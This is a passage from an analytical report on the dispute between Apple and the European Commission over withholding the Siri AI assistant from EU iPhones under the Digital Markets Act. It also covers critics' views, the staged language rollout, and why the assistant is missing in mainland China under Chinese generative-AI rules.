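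The limits of the DMA explain why Apple can launch on the Mac, but they don't explain why third-party assistants are acceptable on a computer that may hold the same messages and photos as the owner's phone. Apple announced the Mac launch in its June statement without addressing this. It could argue that iPhone owners expect a more closed system, since it told the Commission in May that it had built the iPhone's security around keeping apps apart. It could also point out that far more people would be exposed on the iPhone. Both arguments have some force, but they are about the degree of risk and do not fit well with Joswiak's claim that he could imagine nothing "more concerning for privacy and security".

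Tsai makes a similar point about the iPhone itself. People can already install apps that manage their passwords, mail and calendars, and those apps can include AI. A third-party mail app may get more access than the Commission is asking for, because it connects directly to the user's mail server and can change messages as well as read them. Tsai concludes that, except for iMessage, Apple mainly makes such access inconvenient.

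He is right that iPhone owners already trust other companies with sensitive data. But an assistant that can search every message, see the screen and make purchases in other apps is more dangerous than an app that can read one mailbox. A successful attack on the assistant could use all of these abilities together, so the existing apps do not show that full access would be safe.

### From a real risk to an 18-month lead

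The research gives Apple a strong reason not to grant every assistant unrestricted access at once, but much weaker support for the proposal that Siri AI should go first. Apple could avoid the risk just as well by withholding all the new assistants until the agent was ready, which is roughly the current situation for EU iPhone owners. It could also launch a reduced Siri AI and give rivals the same reduced access, starting with tasks that only read data and adding payments and deletions later.

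To justify the lead on security grounds, Apple would need to show that Siri AI is considerably safer than a vetted competitor, that narrower permissions would not be enough in the meantime, and that the agent takes 18 months to introduce. It has argued the first point from the design of its system but has not published tests. On the second, it has criticised the Android draft but has not compared other temporary arrangements for the iPhone.

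The third point is the hardest to assess without the design. Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, accepts that opening up a platform creates security and privacy risks. But he asked Hart why Apple needed so long, when it could have foreseen the interoperability requirement and worked on it alongside Siri AI. Apple has a partial defence. According to Gruber, it raised the idea months before the announcement and wanted to know whether it would be acceptable. That explains why Apple hesitated to build the agent, but the explanation rests on cost and legal uncertainty rather than danger to users.

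The Commission's treatment of Google gives some support to Apple's case for a phased approach. The final Android measures give Google until 2027 to comply, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate*, although Google's own assistant is already on the market. The Commission therefore accepts that opening a phone to rival assistants takes time. But Google has a binding list of measures and a deadline, whereas Apple wanted to launch on the basis of an agent it had not begun to build.

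## The Commission's case: the law allows a launch but requires equal access

The European Commission says that under the DMA, Apple could have launched Siri AI on EU iPhones in September if it had let other companies' assistants use the same features. Apple may still be right that the law caused the delay, because it would presumably have launched in September if the law had not required this. The dispute is over whether Apple could reasonably have met the requirement by launch day, and how hard it tried.

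### Regnier's briefing and the written answer

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied to Apple at a press briefing in Brussels on 9 June, the day after the announcement. He said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prevents the company from introducing new products in the EU. He added that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

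He objected to the exemption mainly because no assistant except Siri AI, which he described as "powered by Google", would have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He also said that Apple had been unable to develop solutions meeting essential EU standards of privacy and security, according to the transcript in Pixel Envy. The Commission therefore expected Apple to open the system and to do so safely.

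The Commission later published a written answer in its *EU Citizens Q&A* on the DMA. The page was public by 18 August, when *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) discussed it. The Commission calls Apple's move a "conscious decision" and rejects the claim that the DMA stopped the release. It says Apple may launch what it likes but must give third parties features equivalent to those its own products have, if the user consents. It adds that it will keep discussing a safe and compliant solution with Apple.

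The same page describes an earlier dispute. In February 2024, Apple announced that it would remove Home Screen web apps (websites that behave like installed apps) from iPhones in the EU. It argued that keeping them under the DMA's browser rules would create security and privacy problems. After discussions with the Commission, it reversed the decision on 1 March. This shows that Apple has overestimated what the law required it to withdraw before, but web apps need far less access to a phone than Siri AI does.

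### Why an 18-month lead could matter

Under ordinary competition law, regulators usually punish a company after proving that it broke the rules. That can take years, and by then most customers may have settled on one product. The DMA imposes duties in advance to keep markets open. In its written answer, the Commission argues that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in AI while the market was still developing.

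Someone who has spent 18 months with an assistant that can search old messages has little reason to switch when a rival gets the same access. App developers might also spend those months adapting their apps to Siri AI and put off the work for other assistants.

Regnier's remark about Google strengthens the argument. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android devices, on which Google's assistant, Gemini, already has privileged access, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Since Siri AI's models build on Gemini technology, a head start for Siri AI on the iPhone would have given assistants based on Google's work an advantage on both main phone systems.

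There is some evidence that the way a phone presents its options affects what people choose. The European Commission cites a report by Mozilla that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA forced Apple to show users a screen for choosing a browser, though Firefox started from a small share.

The harm from a head start is still a prediction. The older Siri had privileges on the iPhone for more than a decade, and they did not stop ChatGPT from attracting hundreds of millions of users. But the older Siri could do little of what people wanted from ChatGPT, and the same privileges would help a capable assistant much more.

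### The wording of Article 6(7)

Article 6(7) of the DMA imposes the interoperability duty on Apple as the gatekeeper for iOS and iPadOS. The duty affects Siri AI because the assistant uses operating system features. The law also allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants as platforms in their own right, but it has not designated Siri or any other assistant.

Any provider of services or hardware can claim access. The article sets no minimum size and requires no track record, so a two-person start-up has the same right as OpenAI. A separate sentence lets companies that reach customers through the platform or offer services alongside it claim the features that Apple uses for its own equivalent services, even if those features are not part of the operating system. Apple therefore could not escape the duty by moving a function out of iOS.

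These companies are entitled to the same hardware and software features that Apple's own services or hardware can use. For Siri AI, these features would probably include searching the Spotlight index, reading the screen and acting in other apps. Apple would not have to hand over Siri AI itself.

Access must be free and "effective", so Apple could not charge a rival for searching the index or offer a version too slow or awkward to compete. In the Android case, the Commission ruled out unnecessarily cumbersome settings and extra friction for users. The large privacy warning, settings screen and restart that Howells would accept might therefore break the rule, unless Siri AI required them too.

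The article has no grace period for new features. Once Siri AI could search someone's messages on an EU iPhone, a rival could ask to do the same. Withholding Siri AI keeps Apple within the law, apparently because Apple has no advantage to share if none of its services on EU iPhones uses the new features.

Apple may protect its system while opening it. The article permits "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software. A measure fails this test if a milder one would work or if it burdens rivals more than the protection warrants. The gatekeeper must justify the measure, so rivals do not first have to prove that they are harmless.

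Apple could plausibly defend a security test or a rule that every assistant must ask the user before making a payment. Making all rivals wait up to 18 months is much harder to justify, because Apple would have to show that no milder measure would protect iPhones.

### Why the duty covers the iPhone but not the Mac

The duty in Article 6(7) applies only to operating systems that the Commission has designated. Apple can therefore give Siri AI exclusive access to features of macOS and visionOS without breaking this rule.

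The DMA can cover computer operating systems, since the Commission has designated Microsoft's Windows. The difference is probably due to the number of users. The Vision Pro is far below the DMA's user threshold, and far fewer people use Macs than Windows computers.

The Commission does not always follow the numerical thresholds. It designated iPadOS, which fell slightly short of the user threshold, because it had eleven times the required number of business users and the Commission thought people were locked in to it. The Commission can also decline to designate a service that meets the thresholds. Apple notified it of its advertising and maps services in November 2025 but argued that they were not important gateways to customers. The Commission designated neither, as it announced in *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026).

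The Mac exception therefore reflects market power, not how dangerous an assistant is on a computer. The Apple Watch's operating system is not on the Commission's list either, so the watch lacks Siri AI only because it depends on a paired iPhone.

### Could Apple have obtained an exemption?

Regnier said the Commission "won't give any exemptions". The DMA does allow the Commission to release a gatekeeper from a particular duty under Articles 9 and 10, but neither article fits Apple's plan well.

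Under Article 9, the Commission can suspend a duty if complying with it would endanger the economic viability of the gatekeeper's business in the EU. The danger must come from exceptional circumstances beyond the company's control, and the suspension can go no further and last no longer than necessary. Apple has continued to sell iPhones in the EU without Siri AI. It also chose the assistant's design and release date, so it would struggle to argue that the problem was beyond its control.

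Article 10 permits exemptions only for public health or public security. Apple could argue that easily hijacked assistants on tens of millions of phones would threaten public security. EU courts generally reserve that term for serious threats to the state or to fundamental interests of society. This would exclude ordinary data theft but might include a very large-scale attack.

Even then, Apple would have to explain why public security required Siri AI to launch before its rivals. Apple would need an exemption only to launch first, which would not make anyone safer.

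A gatekeeper has to submit a reasoned request under either article, and the DMA requires the Commission to publish the resulting decisions. Neither Apple nor the Commission mentioned the articles in their public statements about Siri AI. When Regnier spoke of an exemption, he was probably describing the effect of Apple's plan rather than a formal application.

Another DMA procedure better addresses Apple's complaint about uncertainty. Under Article 8(3), a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to examine whether measures it intends to take would comply with the law. The gatekeeper must explain the measures in a reasoned submission, and the Commission may decline to start the process. Apple could therefore seek an opinion before building its proposed intermediary, but it would need more than a general idea of how the intermediary would work.

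### The 2025 decisions on Apple

The Commission had already spelled out parts of the duty for Apple. In September 2024 it opened two "specification proceedings", in which it works out with a gatekeeper what compliance requires. It adopted binding measures in March 2025. A specification decision does not determine whether the company has broken the law, and it carries no fine.

One set of measures covers nine iOS features for connected devices. For example, it will let users receive iPhone notifications with pictures on other brands' smartwatches and reply to them. Other companies' headphones should pair more easily, and developers can offer alternatives to AirDrop, Apple's tool for sending files between nearby devices.

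The other set governs how Apple handles developers' requests for access. According to the European Commission, Apple must publish clear guidance, answer questions within five working days and let developers comment on a proposed solution before Apple completes it. A developer who disagrees with Apple's approach can ask for an internal review or use a dispute procedure. The form that Apple's engineer recommended to Noel133708 is part of this process.

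Neither decision covers what Siri AI does. No binding ruling yet specifies what Apple must offer rival assistants, and the Commission's statements since June are its interpretation of the general duty. Apple challenged the 2025 measures in the EU's General Court, and judges will ultimately decide how far the duty extends.

The reasoning in the 2025 decisions is nevertheless bad for Apple. Wolters Kluwer quotes the Commission's view that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". The Commission also distinguished a system's integrity from security and privacy more broadly. It argued that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications for restricting access. It also held that a gatekeeper cannot exclude other companies merely because it does not trust them, since outsiders cannot verify its trust.

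Amy Worrall, quoted in *No Siri AI in EU*, explains that a gatekeeper cannot treat itself as inherently more trustworthy than any other company. If Apple's AI can read someone's messages, the user should decide whether another company's AI can read them too.

### The Android measures

The Commission's proceedings on Google are a closer comparison, because they concern AI assistants. They ended with a binding decision on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Apple's announcement. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to benefit in July 2027, though the detailed timetable extends beyond that date.

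| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | The Commission opens the proceedings |
| 27 April 2026 | It publishes draft measures for comment |
| 16 July 2026 | It adopts the binding measures |
| 1 February 2027 | Google must publish draft terms for certifying assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Latest date for nearly all the measures, which Google must include in Android 18 |
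| 1 August 2028 | Latest date for letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

The decision covers 11 Android features. Some let people call up an assistant, for example by holding the home button. Others let the assistant find information in apps and on the screen, carry out tasks in other apps, or use the phone's processor and on-device AI models. Someone could ask a rival assistant to order the items on a shopping list, then use the phone for something else while the assistant opened the list and the supermarket's app in the background.

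If Google adds a new function to any of these features, it must offer it to other companies as soon as its own services can use it. If that rule applied to the iPhone, it would prevent the kind of head start Apple wanted for Siri AI.

The final measures are more cautious than the April draft. Google may now limit five of the most sensitive features to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. These are screen automation, actions inside apps, changes to system settings, central access to the data that apps store on the phone, and proactive suggestions based on what the user is doing. Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants and will have four weeks to assess each application. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

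These five features overlap heavily with Siri AI's main abilities, and Apple's complaints about missing safeguards and vetting predate the July decision. If the Commission treated Apple as it has treated Google, Apple could require rivals to pass a security assessment before searching people's messages or acting in their apps.

Wolters Kluwer finds this hard to reconcile with the 2025 decision. Several of the new conditions come close to testing a developer's trustworthiness, such as the condition that it keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI. The analysis suggests that the Commission probably sees assistants that can act for users as riskier than headphones and watches. This view is close to Apple's and gives Apple a useful precedent.

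Certification does not cover everything Apple fears. The restricted group excludes live access to the microphone, camera and screen, and the ability to keep working in the background. Gruber cannot imagine Apple accepting such a system on the iPhone and mentions "unrestricted background execution" in particular. "Unrestricted" is an overstatement, because Google can still apply rules if they are transparent and non-discriminatory and give other companies the same access as Google's own apps.

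The timetable weakens the Commission's case against Apple's proposed lead, because Gemini in practice keeps a head start almost as long as the one Apple requested.

The Commission's legal answer is that Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024, and that the deadlines do not suspend that duty or declare its past conduct lawful. Even so, a company building a rival assistant faces much the same wait. The difference is that Google launched first and the Commission then told it how to comply, while Apple asked in advance for time to comply later.

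Apple was free to follow Google's course and launch Siri AI while arguing that its existing tools were enough. But launching without equal access would have risked DMA fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for a repeated infringement, and periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Apple had reason to take the risk seriously, because the Commission had fined it €500 million under another part of the DMA in April 2025.

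### A phased launch or an exemption?

The two sides describe Apple's request so differently that they can seem to be talking about separate proposals.

| | Apple's account | The Commission's account |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Launch Siri AI and phase in access for rivals | An exemption from the interoperability duty |
| Duration | 18 months | Variously "18 months", "at least 18 months" and "18+ months" |
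| What Apple offered | A solution it had designed, with a technical proposal | No concrete proposal that would comply with the DMA |
| Earlier contact | Several months of discussions | "A few contacts" |

Apple and the Commission are almost certainly describing the same plan. Siri AI would have had features on EU iPhones that rivals at least partly lacked until the intermediary was complete. Apple could call this a phased launch and the Commission an exemption, and both would be accurate. Pixel Envy reads Regnier's remark the same way.

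Apple's gradual plan differs from a full exemption in two ways. Rivals might have received some features early under the plan, whereas an exemption would have guaranteed them nothing. The Commission's "at least" also suggests that the wait could have exceeded 18 months, and an open-ended delay would be much worse for competitors than a fixed timetable with dates for each feature.

Apple's June statement confirms the most important fact, which is that the company wanted to launch Siri AI before it had finished giving rivals access. The Commission says this plan would break the law, and it does not need its own documents to show that Apple had the plan.

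Public documents contain much less about what Apple submitted. The company told reporters that it had given regulators its plans and a technical proposal six months earlier, according to The Star's *No tech rule exemption for Apple, EU regulators say* (2026). Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that Apple "did not develop proposals" for compliant interoperability. Both could be true if Apple submitted a detailed plan that the Commission did not think would comply. But the unnamed official who dismissed the proposal to the Financial Times as a general concept also said that Apple had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay compliance".

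Apple's May response proves that Apple had described an intermediary to the Commission in writing before the public dispute. The description is short, though, and doesn't show what Apple's engineers presented in private.

The Commission's statements are not entirely consistent either. In June, Regnier said that Apple had been unable to develop solutions meeting EU privacy and security standards, which sounds as if the Commission had examined a proposal. The Commission later complained that Apple had offered nothing concrete. Regnier may only have meant that Apple had failed to produce a solution, but the Commission has not identified the standards or explained what was missing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* that contact continued after the announcement, including a video call on 30 June between Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the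 Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen.

### Apple's legal reply

Apple's fullest published legal argument is in its May response to the Android draft. Apple accepts that Article 6(7) requires interoperability but argues that the Commission has extended the duty beyond the article's wording. It reads the article as covering existing features that a designated operating system controls and that the gatekeeper's own separate services can use. On this reading, gatekeepers need not create new functions for competitors or support uses that they do not pursue with their own services.

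Apple also accuses the Commission of treating the same software both as a feature that Google must share and as a service that benefits from such features. The distinction could matter for Siri AI, because if the assistant is a service that uses the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, rivals have a strong claim to those features. Apple could argue that parts of Siri AI belong to the operating system and are not a separate service, but that would be difficult because Apple itself describes the assistant as connected to distinct system components.

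Apple also says that specification proceedings exist to clarify duties, but that the Commission is using them to write new law, on a timetable too short for a technology as unsettled as AI. It argues that free access to on-device models that cost billions of dollars to develop would threaten intellectual property and encourage free-riding. It adds that the Android draft would increase risks that EU rules on AI and cybersecurity require companies to reduce.

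The article covers only features available to the gatekeeper's own services or hardware, although the European Commission tells the public that "all features controlled by the operating system must be interoperable". If Siri AI looks at the screen only when someone asks it to, Apple can reasonably dispute a rival's right to watch the screen all day. But the Commission's 2025 decision rejects limits on how other companies may use a shared feature, so the courts may have to decide whether constant viewing is a separate feature or another use of the same one.

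Even on Apple's narrower reading, a rival could claim access to the features that Siri AI does use, starting the day Siri AI launched. To justify a delay, Apple would have to rely on the clause that protects the system's integrity and show that making every rival wait was strictly necessary.

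## The critics' case: an unfinished product and a bargaining move

Some critics doubt that Siri AI was ready for EU iPhones in September, although Apple and the Commission, who disagree about the law, both talk as if it had been. These critics say Apple had an unfinished assistant that supported few languages, lost little by skipping Europe during the beta, and used the delay to press for a weaker DMA.

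An unfinished product could explain why nobody can use Siri AI in German, but not why iPhone owners in Ireland cannot use it in English. The evidence that Apple used the delay as leverage is better, though its motives are hard to prove from outside the company.

### The pretext argument

In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, which the German technology site mobiFlip published on 2 November 2026, Oliver Schwuchow argues that Siri AI probably wasn't finished and that Apple used the EU as a pretext. He says many languages were missing even from the test versions, so Apple made the EU the "villain" for the time being. In his view, Apple had several ways to launch there and could have left out certain extras if necessary, as he says Google does with Gemini. He suspects that Apple always meant to bring the final version to the EU, in German, in spring 2027.

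Schwuchow presents this as his own guess. His point about leaving out extras is the strongest part, because rivals could claim less access if Siri AI itself did less. Apple has not publicly explained why it did not offer a reduced version. But even with a reduced version, the DMA would still be the reason EU iPhones lacked the other features, so the point shows only that Apple did not have to withhold everything.

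In *Apple uses Siri AI as anti-EU propaganda, wants to force DMA exemption*, published by Notebookcheck the day after the announcement, Brecher (2026) accused Apple of turning customers against EU policy instead of developing a compliant solution, probably in the hope of influencing EU antitrust law. He also believed that Apple was already working on such a solution, because a screenshot showed that the Siri app could integrate other companies' chatbots. The screenshot is weak evidence, because passing a question to a chatbot is far simpler than letting it search someone's messages and operate their apps. Joswiak also said in June that no Apple engineers were working on that problem.

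The consumer organisation BEUC makes a stronger case. Agustín Reyna writes on its blog that Apple is using consumer protection "as a pretext" to gain an exemption and keep people inside its "walled garden" of products. He cites the precedent of Live Translation, which translates conversations through AirPods. Apple said the DMA prevented it from offering the feature in the EU, but launched it there a few months later. Reyna does not claim that Siri AI was unfinished, and his argument does not depend on that.

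George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, suggests that Apple hopes consumer discontent will make the Commission back down. *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) describes a privacy conference in Brussels at which Apple passionately defended Google's right to keep Android closed to other companies' AI. Colville thinks Apple helped its rival because it feared regulation more than competition. Penfrat, of European Digital Rights, told Hart that the Siri AI delay was "very much a lobbying tactic".

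### Apple's account of the rebuild

Siri's recent history is a reason to suspect that the new version was unfinished. Apple presented a more personal Siri in 2024 but did not release it as planned. Willison (2025) quotes a report on internal meetings at which an Apple manager named Walker said Apple had held the technology back because it worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. Walker said Apple wanted to polish it first, even though competitors might have released it as it was.

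Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri, gave a fuller explanation in June 2026, according to MacTechNews' *Apple erklärt*. Apple had first tried to add new abilities, such as using functions inside apps, to the existing Siri. That version worked internally, but not well enough. Apple already had another design that required much bigger changes, and chose it over a quicker interim release. Rockwell said the company rebuilt Siri from the ground up around new AI models.

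His account supports the critics in one respect: Siri AI was new and late, and Apple itself labelled it a beta. But when Apple judged the earlier version inadequate, it held that version back everywhere, not just in the EU. Rockwell also said that the rebuilt Siri uses the same technology on all of Apple's platforms, so if it was too immature for iPhones in the EU, it should have been too immature for Macs there as well.

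### How well Siri AI worked

Early tests suggest that the English version was good enough to release. Lefebvre (2026) reports in *À travers ces 125 tests, découvrez un aperçu* that the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on iOS 27 and macOS 27, and only a handful failed. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the summer's testing period, calls the assistant "reliably intelligent" despite its bugs. The post describes it as far better than the old Siri and good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use, although its dictation still felt a bit behind.

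On 16 September, two days after the public launch in English, Onizuka (2026) reported in *Siri AI apparaît en français ET en Union européenne sur macOS 27.2* that the first test version of macOS 27.2 included French and worked for Mac owners in the EU. Ten days later, a month before Apple released the French version to the public, Grumiaux (2026) reviewed the test version for the French site Clubic in *On a testé Siri AI en français*. The review described the assistant as grown-up at last but not yet quite mature.

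By December, French Mac owners had had more time to try it, and many had lost interest. In *« Non, mais j'ai essayé »*, Laporte (2026) reports a poll of 1,747 readers of the Apple news site MacGeneration.

| Use of Siri AI on the Mac | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Regularly | 5% |
| Occasionally | 18% |
| Tried it and stopped | 34% |
| Never used it or do not want it | 34% |
| Have an incompatible Mac | 9% |

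So about 60 per cent of the voters who had tried Siri AI had given it up. Those who still used it mostly praised its ability to search their own data and Apple's apps. One reader used it to find an old message thread with the model of a refrigerator they had chosen a year earlier, but added that they had since almost forgotten the assistant existed. Another found out what they had given their sister for Christmas four years before, and a third used it to copy details from an email into the calendar.

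The voters were Apple enthusiasts who chose to answer, and people may find an assistant more useful on a phone than at a desk. The result still somewhat supports the idea that Apple lost little by keeping Siri AI off EU iPhones for a few months. It does not show that the product was too unfinished to launch, because Apple launched it in French on the Mac.

### What it takes to add a language

A voice assistant needs several parts to work in each language. Speech recognition must turn sound into text across a range of accents and recognize the names of people, streets and songs. The language model must interpret the request and match it to the right content and app actions, even if an app labels them in another language. A mistake in a name can send a message to the wrong person. For spoken replies, the assistant also needs a natural-sounding voice.

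The company then has to repeat its safety tests. A filter that catches a dangerous request or a hostile email in English may miss the same text in German, and a confirmation question that is clear in one language may be ambiguous in another.

Understanding written text is often the easiest part, because modern language models learn many languages together. Cattafesta (2026), in *Bonne nouvelle*, describes a reader named François who tried the first beta in June, in France, on an American iPhone. Siri AI officially supported only English then, but it already understood written French. When François asked about his mother's old MacBook, Siri AI found the details she had given in a conversation the month before and answered in French.

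Language support is more restrictive for speech. Adorno (2026) explains in *Siri AI Finally Expands Beyond English* that people who switch languages must wait for the phone to download new on-device models. After that, the assistant understands speech only in the chosen language.

Typing is more flexible. Adorno could start a conversation in English and continue it in Portuguese or French, although Siri AI had to search online when asked to translate something into Hungarian. He notes that ChatGPT and Gemini let people switch languages freely, even when speaking, and says it is unclear why Siri AI does not.

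German may therefore be missing because Apple has not finished the speech, app actions and testing, rather than because Apple's models cannot understand the language. That fits part of mobiFlip's argument but does not explain why Apple finished other languages first.

### Why German has to wait

Apple has not said publicly why it is adding languages to Siri AI in this order, but it may be repeating an earlier rollout. It added most of the languages for its other Apple Intelligence features in two rounds in 2025, and it is adding them to Siri AI in the same order, with some conspicuous omissions.

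| Added to Apple Intelligence | Now in Siri AI, or promised by the end of 2026 | Still missing from Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | German, Italian, Simplified Chinese |
| Autumn 2025 | Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese | Danish, Dutch, Swedish |

The missing languages are the ones spoken mainly where iPhones do not have Siri AI, and technical difficulty is unlikely to explain that. Norwegian, Danish and Swedish are closely related, for example, but Apple has promised only Norwegian, and Norway is outside the EU.

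If Apple postponed these languages because they would bring in few iPhone users, then German is late because of the dispute with the EU, and mobiFlip is wrong to treat the dispute as a cover for the lack of German. This is only an inference from the order.

### Why English is missing in Dublin but not in Belfast

The unfinished-product argument fails for the languages that Siri AI already supports. Since 14 September, English speakers with a recent iPhone have been able to use it in Belfast but not in Dublin, because Ireland is in the EU and Northern Ireland is not. Since 26 October, French speakers have been able to use it on the same phones in Geneva but not in Lyon. The beta label cannot explain these differences either, since Apple released the beta both inside and outside the EU, withholding it only from EU iPhones and iPads and the watches that depend on them.

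The Mac provides a second comparison, within one country. The DMA's interoperability duty does not cover the Mac or Vision Pro, and a defender of Apple quoted by Brussels Signal (2026) argues that the launch on those devices "shows the constraint is the regulation, not the technology". That is right about the assistant itself in English and French.

However, Apple had not built the Trusted System Agent or any other way for rivals to get the same access, and Tsai calls the agent "vaporware" in *No Siri AI in EU*. A better version of the critics' claim is that Apple had an assistant it was willing to release, but not the additional software it wanted before opening EU iPhones to competitors.

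### Pressure for a weaker law

Apple attacked the DMA well before it announced Siri AI. Colville says the company called for the law's repeal in 2025, and Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for open competition on the web, also refers to that call. Apple's public statement that September, *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), was milder. In it, Apple urged regulators to take "a closer look" at how the law affected its customers and warned that the list of features delayed in the EU would "probably get longer".

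In spring 2026, the Commission concluded in its first review of the DMA that the law was "fit for purpose" and did not need revision. Apple announced the Siri AI delay about six weeks later. The timing fits the bargaining explanation, but it is weak evidence because Apple presents its new software every June.

Apple's publicity is more telling. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release in which Apple tried to establish its version of events early. Hart reports that Apple also devoted part of its June presentation to the EU and held press briefings about it, but covered Siri AI's absence from China in a one-sentence footnote. Apple clearly wanted Europeans to blame the DMA, but its explanation could still be true, because a company can campaign against a law that really does constrain it.

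The delay did produce some public pressure. Apple Must's *Siri v EU* reported a petition against the European decision and blamed regulators for refusing a constructive compromise. In Euronews, Markeviciute (2026) said the delay had turned the DMA from a "Brussels bubble debate into a consumer issue" and asked what measurable benefits the law had brought. In October, Clubic's headline for *Siri AI sur iPhone* (Rahmoune, 2026) accused Apple of wanting to frustrate European consumers to put pressure on Brussels.

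Joswiak told reporters that withholding Siri AI was not an effort "to be punitive over our feelings for the DMA" and that Apple had worked hard to avoid it.

BEUC's example of Live Translation fits both the critics' account and Apple's. In Reyna's view, Apple said it could not launch the feature and then did. But Apple said in its 2025 statement that the feature was delayed while engineers worked to keep private conversations from other companies, and a launch a few months later is consistent with that. The launch does show that an Apple feature blocked by the DMA can reach the EU without a change in the law.

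### What the delay costs Apple

Apple's defenders doubt that it would give up so much for a bargaining position. "No company lightly withholds a flagship feature from its best-selling devices", says Dirk Auer, a competition specialist at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), in its *Apple’s EU Siri AI Delay Shows DMA Reducing Competition, Auer Says* (2026). He argues that keeping Siri AI out of the EU leaves Europeans with fewer assistants to choose from, the opposite of what the DMA is for. ICLE has also documented European delays to Google's Gemini and Meta's Threads. Those delays weaken any explanation that depends only on Apple's trouble with Siri, although other large companies may also have an interest in pressuring the EU.

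Europe made up nearly 27 per cent of Apple's sales last year, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. That figure overstates what is at stake, because Apple's "Europe" sales region also includes India, the Middle East, Africa and non-EU European countries such as the United Kingdom, and because Apple still sells iPhones in the EU. Gruber questions whether iPhone owners there would switch to Android over the lack of Siri AI, since the Commission has also found fault with Android's built-in AI. Tsai concludes that Apple is not bothered enough by the loss to act, and that it may be able to use its EU customers as a bargaining chip.

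Open Web Advocacy had earlier called Apple's threats to withhold features "a bluff". It expected Apple to delay an occasional token feature but not to seriously risk its profitable iPhone sales in the EU. Siri AI is more than a token feature. By early December, Apple had kept its most important new feature off EU iPhones for almost three months and given up sales of HomeView there. Apple still loses less by withholding an unfinished product than it would with a finished one, but the loss will grow as other companies' apps connect to the assistant, so the delay may hurt Apple more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

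Jack Wellborn, whom Tsai also quotes, accepts much of the case against Apple and thinks the company is acting out of "greed and spite," but he also finds the Commission's enforcement of the DMA difficult and capricious. His example is iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control an iPhone from a Mac and which Apple also withholds in the EU. He says critics who blame only spite imply that there is an obvious legal way to offer the feature, but they never explain what that way is.

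## Why Siri AI is missing from mainland China

Apple cannot offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China until regulators have cleared it. By early December 2026, regulators had registered Apple Intelligence for iPhones, tablets and laptops, but the version Apple was about to release there did not include Siri AI. The DMA does not apply in China, and Apple does not mention rival assistants when explaining why Siri AI is missing there.

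Apple explains the exclusion in one sentence of *WWDC26* (2026), the overview of its June announcements. It excludes China from Siri AI and everything else new in Apple Intelligence "while Apple works through regulatory requirements", but does not name the requirements. The exclusion is wider than the one in the EU, where iPhones did get the new photo-editing and Safari tools that Apple announced the same day as Siri AI.

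### What Chinese law requires

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those of foreign companies. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, have applied these requirements broadly to public chatbots.

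Providers are also responsible for what their models produce. They must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that, for example, incites people to subvert the state, damages national unity or spreads harmful falsehoods. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it. Under testing guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of legitimate ones.

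These duties are awkward for an assistant like Siri AI. If someone in Shanghai asked it about a political event, it would search the web and write an answer, and Apple would be responsible for that answer.

Chinese rules also require companies to use local data centres and process data within the country, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*. Apple must also let the government approve continuing updates to its models after launch, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a MacRumors article based largely on a Bloomberg report.

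Apple appears to be addressing the content rules partly with a filter on the phone. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reported that code in the fifth iOS 27 beta described a required "security mechanism" that the phone would download and update automatically. A local company, not named in the code, would supply it. According to the code, the phone would process requests itself and not send them to Apple or the supplier.

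### Apple's Chinese partners

The Interim Measures do not require models to be Chinese, and regulators have registered Apple's own. But in practice Apple needs a domestic supplier for anything its own models cannot do, because the OpenAI and Google models it relies on elsewhere are not available in China. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the big American AI companies have themselves banned or restricted Chinese users and are unlikely to win clearance.

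Apple reportedly talked to Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. It has announced a partnership with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The evidence for the other arrangements is more mixed.

| Company | Part in the mainland version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | On-device models adapted for mainland users | Official registration and Chinese press reports |
| Alibaba | Qwen answers wider questions, writes text and analyses images | Confirmed by both companies |
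| Baidu | Image search in Visual Intelligence | Press reports, at first from an unnamed source |
| Unidentified local company | Security mechanism | Code in a test version of iOS |

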